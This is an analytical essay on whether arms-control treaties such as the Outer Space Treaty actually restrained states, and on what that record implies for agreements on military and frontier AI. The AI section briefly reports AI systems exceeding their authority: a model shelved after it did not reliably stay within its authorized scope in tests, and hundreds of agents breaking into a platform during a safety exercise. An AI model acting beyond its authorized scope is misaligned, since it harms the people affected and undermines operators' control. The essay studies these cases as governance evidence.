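James Moltz argues that governments learned restraint by damaging an environment they shared. His best example is the American test Starfish Prime, whose radiation threatened the United States' own satellites and astronauts. Less than a month later, Rusk told Kennedy that some of the tests were "creating a problem for us in space." This kind of damage gives a government a selfish reason to stop testing, whether or not its rival is trustworthy.

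Moltz's explanation fits the test ban much better than the Outer Space Treaty. An undetonated nuclear weapon does not add radiation to its orbit, and a lunar garrison does not damage satellites. Environmental damage also did not prevent later tests of conventional anti-satellite weapons. Buono counts thirteen Soviet tests in the six years after testing resumed in the mid-1970s, and in 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. If governments had learned to protect the space environment in general, they would have had good reason to avoid making debris as well as radiation.

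Paul Stares, who wrote a history of American military space policy, puts more weight on presidential decisions. He describes Kennedy's presidency as a period "of false hopes and false starts" for people who wanted a large military space program. Buono adds that Kennedy authorized anti-satellite missiles but refused the Air Force's wider plans. Gallagher and Steinbruner use the term "contingent restraint" for the American policy of keeping anti-satellite work at a low level as long as the Soviet Union did the same. A president could follow such a policy without a treaty, and a later president could reverse it.

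Stares's account weakens the claim that the treaty held back the Air Force, because Kennedy had already done so by 1963. But Kennedy was seeking agreements with Moscow then, and he might have refused the Air Force less often if he had thought no agreement was possible.

### What officials told the Senate

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the Outer Space Treaty in March and April 1967. Senators worried about national defense had good reason to ask what the United States would lose. In Buono's account of the hearings, no official names a weapon the United States would have built without the treaty.

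Goldberg's testimony shows that he thought the treaty interfered little with military plans. Senator Carlson asked about putting a satellite over Vietnam to light up the country all night, an idea he believed the military had considered. Goldberg replied that the treaty would not affect it "by one iota," according to the extract in JAXA's *Weapon of Mass Destruction*. He took "weapons of mass destruction" to mean weapons with destructive power comparable to a nuclear weapon's.

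Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without the United States knowing, but he did not think so few would be a significant threat. If he was right, the United States gave up very little but also gained very little from the Soviet promise.

General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the best case that the treaty would have an effect later. He told the committee that "psychological and world opinion factors" would discourage states from breaking it, which is close to a description of lock-in. This was a prediction, but Wheeler had less reason than a diplomat to exaggerate the power of world opinion.

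All of these officials wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so they had a reason not to mention sacrifices. Senators were free to object, which makes their votes useful evidence. The Senate had approved the test ban in 1963 by 80 to 19. It approved the space treaty by 88 to 0 according to Buono, or 88 to 1 according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*. The test ban, which ended tests the United States was conducting, met far more resistance. Politics had changed between the two votes, so they are only a rough measure of what each treaty required, but they are consistent with the testimony.

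President Johnson also spoke about the future when he said, in Atomic Archive's *Remarks at the Signing of the Treaty on Outer Space*, that the treaty means satellites "will remain free of nuclear weapons." He promised to preserve an existing situation and did not claim to have stopped a program.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

McDougall could accept all of Caldicott and Eisendrath's facts about weapons and still disagree with them, because he judges the treaty as an attempt to make space a sanctuary, and it plainly failed to keep military competition out. Caldicott and Eisendrath judge it as a limit on the arms race, and a ban on the most destructive weapons can count as a limit even if many others remain legal.

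As Buono explains it, Moltz's even broader term "strategic restraint" includes diplomacy, arms control, civilian control of the space program, a public commitment to peaceful uses and self-discipline in developing military technology. Kennedy's refusal to fund an Air Force project counts as restraint in this sense, but it counts as restraint by a treaty only if the treaty, or the prospect of one, was the reason he refused.

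Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether the treaty checked Soviet expansion, as Dolman claims, whether it helped later negotiations, as Brands claims, and what part it played in ending FOBS. Buono cites a 1991 report in which the Russian missile forces attributed the program's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defense in the 1970s. FOBS was partly a way around such defenses, so it became less useful when the United States did not build a strong one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 may therefore have done more than the Outer Space Treaty to make FOBS unnecessary.

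### Which counterfactual the archives support

American records best support the modest claim that even without the treaty of 1967, the United States would not have put nuclear weapons in orbit or built a military base on the Moon over the next several years. Its leaders had already rejected both and were cutting back even on military space activities that remained legal. The Pentagon's spending on space fell from $6 billion in 1969 to $3.8 billion in 1975, according to Buono. An expensive new orbital weapon would have had to compete for funds in a shrinking budget.

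The same argument is weaker for the 1980s. Annual spending on the American Space Defense program, which included anti-satellite weapons, had risen from $100,000 in 1974 to more than $41 million in 1978. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched a demonstration model of Polyus, an orbiting platform meant to attack American satellites with a laser, but it malfunctioned and fell toward the Pacific. Article IV did not forbid the laser because it was not a weapon of mass destruction. By then both governments wanted some kind of weapon in orbit, and without the treaty they might have considered nuclear ones more seriously.

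Historians cannot yet settle what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaty or the 1963 resolution. It might have built only FOBS, because a missile in a silo was easier to control than a bomb in orbit. Or it might have kept a few bombs in orbit for intimidation, as American intelligence analysts thought possible in 1962. Finding a Soviet proposal for permanently orbiting weapons, with a record of why the leadership rejected it, would do more to settle the question than any further American testimony.

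## Comparisons across many agreements

Some political scientists try to measure the effects of treaties by comparing many signatories or many agreements, instead of arguing about what would have happened without a particular treaty. Their main obstacle is the selection effect, since many signatories would have acted the same way without signing.

Suppose ten governments sign a ban on a weapon and nine comply. If those nine would have done without the weapon anyway, the treaty had no effect, despite a compliance rate of 90 percent. Now suppose three of the nine have come to want the weapon since signing and abstain only because of the treaty. Without it, six governments would have abstained instead of nine, so the treaty has an effect of 30 percentage points, though the compliance rate is still 90 percent. Comparing signatories with governments that refused to sign does not solve the problem,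 because those governments may have refused because they wanted the weapon.

### Shallow agreements

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had concluded from high rates of compliance that treaties needed little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compared this to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music, and governments can similarly achieve high compliance by choosing treaties that require little of them. They argued that the better measure is a treaty's "depth of cooperation," the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

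They used a model of two trading countries to show why depth matters. Each country does best if it keeps its own tariffs high while the other lowers them, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If both start with tariffs of 100 percent, an agreement to cut them by 5 percent will hold as long as each can answer cheating by suspending the agreement for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. High compliance with little enforcement may therefore mean that governments are avoiding deep agreements.

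The arms treaties of the 1970s fit this argument. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and governments broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers limited to 33,000 tons displaced closer to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

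The treaties that ended the Cold War are harder to reconcile with this argument, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that Soviet politics had changed so much that earlier weapons production no longer shows what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is reasonable, but one could explain away almost any deep treaty that followed a change of government policy in a similar way.

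Their measure can also understate a treaty's effect in empty places. They suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend just before it, to estimate what would have happened without a treaty. For missiles on the ocean floor, both estimates are zero. The Seabed Treaty would therefore count as shallow even if each superpower had been ready to deploy them as soon as the other did. The method works better for the test ban, because both superpowers had recently been conducting the kinds of tests it banned.

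### Does a treaty constrain or screen?

The most detailed dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other current transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of their yearly records and nonsignatories in 76 percent.

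The treaty cannot have caused most of that gap. The Fund usually urges countries to sign only after they have lifted most of their restrictions. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signature. An earlier study by Beth Simmons allowed for measurable differences between countries and found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also tried to allow for differences nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. The estimated effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost disappeared after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments, because the effort of qualifying keeps out those unlikely to comply.

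Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government may sign in good faith and later face a crisis that makes breaking its promise attractive. Its reputation is then at stake in a way that a nonsignatory's is not, which is the lock-in idea. They also argued that governments may lift restrictions before signing because they plan to sign, in which case the change is partly an effect of the treaty. But von Stein had pointed out that restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, which is hard to explain if governments were trying to build a reputation.

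Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model with and without its correction for unmeasured selection. The correction lowered the first-year effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points, so most of the difference between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. They then matched 42 to 47 new signatories with similar countries that had not signed. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 points less likely to restrict payments (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 43 points).

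Simmons and Hopkins matched countries on signs of commitment to an open economy, but matching cannot rule out the unmeasured differences that worried von Stein. Both sides found some constraint soon after a country lifted its restrictions or signed, though they disagree about how large the effect is and how long it lasts. This is evidence against the idea that selection must explain all compliance. It does not show how much a treaty can restrain a government that sees its security at risk.

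The same method would not work for the Outer Space Treaty's ban on bombs in orbit, because it requires comparing the signatories with similar countries that did not sign, and no third superpower stayed outside the treaty. China comes closest, since it worked on an orbital missile before joining, but its space program was far less advanced than the American or Soviet one.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

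The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, offers more cases than the treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compiled a table of quantitative studies, 13 of which tested whether the treaty was associated with the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the results vary and examines whether statistics can answer the question at all.

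In 2016 Fuhrmann and Lupu gave two reasons to expect the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to have an effect, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The first is that the treaty makes governments less uncertain about each other's abilities and intentions, which gives them more to lose by cheating and provides the reassurance that rivals who fear each other need. The second is that domestic politics help the treaty work.

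CSIS notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew, so the claim leaves out the countries that wanted the weapons enough to stay outside or leave. A better argument for the treaty's effect is that there are now nine nuclear powers, when many people once expected 25 to 30 within a few decades, though this depends on whether the forecast was sound.

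### What three successes can show

The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed are too few to show statistically whether they restrained states or states had little interest in the banned weapons. If each place had a 90 percent chance of staying free of those weapons without a treaty, independently of the others, all three would stay free 73 percent of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>). If treaties always worked, all three would stay free 100 percent of the time. Someone who began with even odds between these two views should, after seeing all three stay free, be only 58 percent confident that the treaties worked.

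If each place had only a 50 percent chance of staying free of the weapons without a treaty, the same three successes would justify 89 percent confidence. The result therefore depends mostly on how likely governments were to deploy the weapons without a treaty. That likelihood has to be estimated from evidence about the particular weapons, because neither monetary records nor studies of nuclear proliferation can supply it.

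### A survey of weapons bans

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to recent treaties. For each attempt, they recorded the weapon, the date and type of rule, whether the rule was legally binding, its purpose and whether it succeeded.

| Ban or limit | Year | Verdict | Main purpose |
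|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | 1899 | Successful on the battlefield | Avoid unnecessary suffering |
| Projectiles filled with poison gas | 1899 | Failed in the First World War | Avoid unnecessary suffering |
| Projectiles dropped from balloons | 1899, 1907 | Short-lived | Reduce civilian casualties |
| Weapons in Antarctica | 1959 | Successful | Limit arms races |
| Weapons of mass destruction in space | 1967 | Successful | Maintain strategic stability |
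| Weapons on the Moon | 1967 | Successful | Limit arms races |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 1971 | Successful | Maintain strategic stability |
| Missile defenses | 1972 | Successful during the Cold War, then collapsed | Maintain strategic stability |

Scharre and Lamberth define success as restraint in how states develop, produce, deploy or use a weapon. But they write that bans on expanding war into new places succeeded only when the weapons had low military value and the rule was clear. They can therefore count a ban as successful even if it changed no state's plans.

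They group the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Arms control is desirable when a weapon seems horrible or destabilizing compared with its military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armed forces can follow it in practice, each side can see whether the other complies, and few countries need to agree. Rules that required submarines to warn merchant ships before attacking were impractical because a surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shoot.

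The need to observe compliance also helps explain why arms control is rare. Inspections that reassure a rival may reveal weaknesses in the inspected country's forces. In the seabed talks, Moscow wanted all installations open to inspection, which would have given it access to non-nuclear American equipment. Inspection is less of a problem in places where governments have no installations, such as the Moon, because it would reveal little about their forces.

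Some successful bans covered useful weapons. Police forces use expanding bullets because they stop people more effectively, but armies have mostly not used them in battle. The major powers also held large stocks of chemical weapons in the Second World War and barely used them against each other. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation mattered more than the treaty of 1925. The case is therefore stronger evidence that enemies can restrain themselves than that a treaty restrained them.

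### Projectiles from balloons

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years. They worried that a new kind of vehicle could fly over the front and bomb undefended cities, but did not know how useful it would become. The ban expired shortly after the first airplane flight in 1903. Governments renewed it in 1907 and added a rule against bombarding undefended places "by whatever means," which also covered airplanes.

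A month after the First World War began, a German airship attacked the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Both sides soon bombed cities. Germany alone made 51 airship raids and 27 airplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people.

The 1899 ban on bombing from the air came early, before airplanes existed. Demand was uncertain because nobody knew what aircraft could do. Scharre and Lamberth mention no weapon that a government scrapped to comply, so the ban probably required little sacrifice at first. The five-year limit worked like an exemption, since it let governments reconsider once they knew more. The clearest result is that the ban did not hold once governments wanted to bomb from the air. Either breaking the ban or refusing to renew it would show that lock-in was weak.

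The balloon ban shows that an early agreement may not last once the banned weapon becomes useful. Aircraft quickly proved useful for jobs that other weapons could not do. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on bombs in orbit has lasted much longer because, for most of that time, states had less reason to break it, since ballistic missiles did most of an orbiting bomb's work better.

### Blinding lasers

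In the early 1990s, people began to worry that armies would soon be able to field lasers that permanently blinded soldiers. In 1995 the parties to a convention on inhumane conventional weapons adopted a protocol that forbids using lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision.

The governments acted before such lasers were in general use, so the timing alone does not show whether they gave anything up. There was probably some demand for the weapon, since a blinded soldier cannot fight and many armed forces could have built it. But the protocol was easy to comply with because it still allows "dazzlers," lasers that blind only temporarily and have a similar effect in battle. This exemption also suggests that governments cared more about disabling an enemy soldier for a time than about blinding him for life.

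According to Scharre and Lamberth, no country has fielded a permanently blinding laser, partly because the ban is so narrow. The ban may have discouraged armies from developing the weapon, or they may have ignored it anyway because dazzlers were good enough. If an army canceled a blinding laser around 1995, its reasons would be the best evidence of which explanation is right.

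## What the record implies for early AI agreements

Scharre and Lamberth surveyed past weapons bans to learn what might make limits on military AI work. They conclude that governments probably can't ban every military use of AI, because it has so many civilian uses, but that they could restrict particular military uses. They also think small steps now, such as more talks about how armed forces may use AI, would make a later agreement more likely.

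In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, draws lessons from nuclear arms control. He argues that norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organized groups of experts can get governments to accept limits. He also warns that many military AI systems will have accidents that nobody foresees, so a promise to keep humans in control may give little protection.

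### Two arguments about acting early

The argument for early agreements is that governments can give up a technology more easily before their armed forces deploy it. At that stage, few budgets, careers or war plans depend on the technology, and nobody yet knows which country a limit would hurt most. After deployment, the people who operate and sell the technology will defend it, but lock-in may still hold a government to an earlier promise.

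Skeptics reply that governments can guess which technologies will matter and will agree to limit only the others, which would make an early agreement easy to reach but useless.

Scharre and Lamberth summarize work by two legal scholars that provides evidence for both sides. Sean Watts found that weapons are harder to regulate once armed forces have deployed them widely, as the optimists would expect. However, he found a mixed record for new weapons, since governments tried to regulate bombing from the air early on but resisted limits on submarines. Rebecca Crootof found that an existing rule can make later arms control more successful, unless technology makes the weapon more useful. That exception is a serious problem for the optimists, because an early promise is supposed to restrain a weapon even if it becomes more useful.

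The Cold War treaties suggest that agreements can sometimes restrain weapons programs that militaries still have reasons to pursue. In 1980 the Pentagon counted the Seabed Treaty as a major drawback of its Orca missile, and the test ban held although both superpowers still had military reasons to test. But Orca had other faults, and underground testing replaced much of what the superpowers gave up. An AI agreement that banned something with no good substitute would be a harder test of whether treaties can restrain militaries.

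### Five agreements and the five tests

Governments have already made several agreements about AI, and the table applies the five tests to them.

| Agreement | Timing | Demand for what it limits | Cost so far | What it leaves open | Conduct since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Before any known plan to let AI decide on a launch | None known | None | AI in warning and planning | No known breach |
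| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | While states were adding AI to military systems | Probably some | None | Everything, since it is not binding | India endorsed human control in 2026 |
| Mandate for talks on autonomous weapons, 2026 | After the first reported uses in war | Strong | None | Whether any rules will be binding | Talks run to 2028 |
| White House accord, 2026 | After companies had released advanced AI | Strong | Audits and internal controls | Building and selling AI | Too recent to judge |
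| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | After serious AI incidents | Strong | Very little | All development | Rules for the incident channel still undefined |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." At the time, they were probably ruling out something neither government wanted to do. A president who let a machine decide would lose the most important power of the office and might start a war by accident. Each government also had reason to care about the other's promise, because a faulty system in either country could destroy the other's cities.

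The promise has the weakness Maas warned about, because it covers only the decision to launch. An AI system could still analyze radar signals, recommend targets or show a president how many minutes remain to decide. If it falsely reported an attack, a human might order a launch without breaking the promise.

The United Nations General Assembly tried to cover more of the process in December 2025. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies that rule out launch decisions by AI alone. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents.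 According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state either voted against the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the nine opponents, must have abstained.

The United States and China had therefore both made the narrow promise, but neither voted for the wider demand. Britain and France also voted no, although the resolution noted their long-standing policy of human control. The nuclear powers may want to use AI in the systems that inform a launch decision, in which case the wider rule would restrict something they value. But they had other reasons to object, because the resolution also asked them to disclose more about their nuclear policies and called the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

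A broader resolution on military AI shows how easily a government can abandon a position it took in a nonbinding vote. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed it in committee. The United States voted for it that year but, after the presidency changed, voted against a similar text in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the new text risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control of a critical technology.

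The narrow principle has continued to attract support. On October 19, 2026, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told the United Nations that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). His statement broadens acceptance of the norm, but India did not say that it had given up any plan in order to comply.

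### The autonomous-weapons talks

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Unlike AI that could order a nuclear launch, such weapons already have buyers. Activists say armed forces have used such drones in a few conflicts, though not yet widely (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). The talks on regulating these weapons are therefore a good test of whether governments can still agree after interest in a weapon has begun to grow.

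Talks on autonomous weapons began more than a decade ago under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which governments added the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature," which left open whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts reached consensus on the elements that month but did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding.

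The convention's review conference took up autonomous weapons in Geneva in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled. The delegates agreed on a compromise early on November 21. It gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

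Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years." Nakamitsu is right that the experts previously had no mandate to develop an instrument. But the compromise does not require any government to change a weapon, so it is not yet evidence of restraint.

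Procedure has held back a treaty on autonomous weapons more than a lack of support has. In 2023, 164 states voted in a UN committee for the first resolution on these weapons, and 163 voted for the latest one in October 2026. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Supporters could negotiate a strong treaty elsewhere, as governments did for land mines, but countries that make many of the weapons might not join. The United States and Russia never joined the land-mine treaty.

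This outcome fits the skeptical argument well. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers when armies could use dazzlers instead. A remotely piloted drone is a poorer substitute for an autonomous one, because an enemy can jam the radio link and a pilot can control only a limited number of drones at once.

Ukraine's position poses a problem for the skeptics. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one. Ukraine is at war and has strong reasons to want autonomous drones, but it also has to fear Russia's, so it might gain from a ban that both sides kept. Its support would be stronger evidence of mutual fear if Russia had been ready to agree. Russia was likely to block a binding rule, so Ukraine could support one without expecting to give anything up.

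Even a binding rule would be hard to check. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how much a human took part in an attack. Two physically identical drones could differ only in whether their software waits for a person to press a button, and an army could change that overnight.

### The accord and the dialogue

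On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

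The companies signed the accord after they had deployed advanced systems, and it does not forbid them to build any. It may become more burdensome, since an auditor could find something that a company would rather not fix. The companies may also have signed because a voluntary accord makes a binding law less likely. The best evidence of restraint would be a company changing or delaying a profitable product because an auditor objected to it. Even this would show little about whether rival governments can restrain each other, because the accord binds no Chinese company.

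Washington and Beijing had announced a more limited arrangement four days earlier, after Xi's visit to the United States. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue," according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents it covered or what information each side would share.

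In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The dialogue forbids nothing, so it can matter only if it changes what each side believes about the other. Suppose AI agents from an American company shut down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is an even chance that the attack was deliberate. Washington then reports that it was an accident. If Washington would report 90 percent of real accidents but also falsely report half of deliberate attacks as accidents, Beijing should raise its estimate that this was an accident only from 50 to 64 percent (0.45/0.70). If technical records made lying so hard that only 10 percent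 of deliberate attacks were falsely reported, the estimate should rise to 90 percent. The dialogue would therefore help much more if the two governments agreed on what evidence to send with such reports.

The United States and China would also need to learn of AI incidents themselves before they could tell each other about them. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations would allow.

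### When a company promise becomes expensive

AI companies provide a faster test of lock-in, because some of their early safety promises have already become hard to keep. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced the policy containing that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

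The change gives skeptics a clear example of a promise that lasted only until it mattered. It is strong evidence that a one-sided promise can fail under competition, but weaker evidence about a promise that rivals make to each other, because Anthropic had made its promise alone. A company that stops while others continue gets the worst outcome in the game of mutual fear, and the new condition protects Anthropic from that outcome.

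In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision passes the tests of timing, demand and cost better than anything in the agreements between governments, since OpenAI had built the model and intended to sell it.

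It is less clear that a promise caused OpenAI to hold the model back. A model that exceeds its instructions can harm customers and expose its maker to lawsuits, so OpenAI might have done the same without any safety policy. Similarly, before any treaty required it, Kennedy postponed nuclear tests in space because they endangered American astronauts. An internal record showing that managers wanted to release the model and that a safety rule stopped them would settle the question.

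Neither case can show much about states. A company can rewrite its own policy without anyone else's consent or the notice that the space and seabed treaties require. But courts and regulators can punish a company in ways that nobody can punish the United States or China. A company that falls behind may lose its customers or go bankrupt, while a government may fear losing a war. States could therefore be either better or worse at keeping their promises than companies have been.

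### What carries over from the Cold War

Mutual fear is the part of the Cold War record that applies best to AI. Washington and Beijing could both suffer if an AI system attacked a hospital, a power grid or a nuclear command network without orders, so both would want to prevent this even if they never trusted each other. But both also hope to win the AI race. McGuire says that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Accepting a limit on AI in general would mean giving up that hope, whereas accepting a ban on something that mainly increases the danger of accidents would not.

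Narrow bans remain useful. An AI agreement will probably have to exempt most of what armed forces and companies want, just as the ban on bombs in orbit exempted reconnaissance satellites and missiles. It could also lock states into their promise, as the earlier treaties did, because the promise would be just as public.

States had little demand for lunar bases or bombs in orbit, but AI has uses in almost every part of an armed force and an economy. Klare notes that Trump has called for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI.

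AI also isn't confined to a bounded place. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Anduiza (2026) discusses in *Latin America's Long Game*, keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and, like the Antarctic Treaty, covers an area with a boundary on a map. Almost every AI system is also as hard to classify as a satellite antenna in Antarctica, since the same model may plan deliveries of food to a supermarket and ammunition to an army.

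AI agreements may also have to restrain more actors. In the game of mutual fear, a state abstains only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rivals will. Suppose it is 90 percent sure of each rival independently, and that a single violation is as bad as many. With six rivals it is 53 percent sure that all will abstain (0.9<sup>6</sup>), but with seven it is only 48 percent sure, so it deploys. The treaties on space and the seabed depended mainly on two governments that controlled their own weapons, while an AI agreement may depend on several governments and on companies that can lose control of what they build. VOA reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

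### Two cheap bans

Suppose governments adopt two bans that require nobody to give up anything today. One forbids AI systems from ordering a nuclear launch. The other forbids autonomous weapons that receive no human instructions and nobody can switch off.

The launch ban could matter later. Automatic retaliation would look attractive to a government that came to fear a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. Suppose this government is now really tempted, so that abstaining is worth 3 to it and deploying alone is worth 4. If breaking the ban carries a political penalty of 3, but only when others find out, the ban works as long as the chance of discovery is above one in three. At one in four, the expected penalty is 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1 from deploying, so the government deploys. At one in two, the expected penalty is 1.5, so it abstains.

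The other ban would probably never restrain a military program, whatever the penalty for breaking it. An army gains nothing from a weapon it cannot direct or stop. A weapon with a list of targets and an off switch would be legal, so if armies came to want much more autonomy, they could have it without breaking the rule.

Compliance alone would not distinguish the two bans, but the following observations would help.

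| Where to look | Sign that the ban has gained force | Sign that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Military proposals | Officers propose the banned system and lawyers or ministers cite the ban against it | Nobody proposes it, even as threats and technology change |
| Budgets | A funded project changes its design to comply | Projects continue unchanged because the definition does not reach them |
| Operations | Crews keep a slower human procedure that commanders want to automate | The required human step has no effect on how the system works |
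| Diplomacy | A government seeks an exception or a looser reading | Governments renew the text without argument |

No single sign is enough to show that an agreement restrained a military program. Lawyers may cite a ban to block a proposal that was too expensive anyway, and a government that seeks an exception may get it. But it would count as restraint if officers wanted automatic retaliation, had the funding and a workable design for it, and gave it up because of the agreement.

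The 2024 statement resembles the launch ban in what it forbids, but neither country gave the other any way to check compliance. The resolution that both declined to support would have helped a little. A published policy on who must approve a launch, and how, would not prove compliance, but legislators and officers could check a proposed system against its specific terms. That could raise the chance of discovering a prohibited system before anyone builds it.
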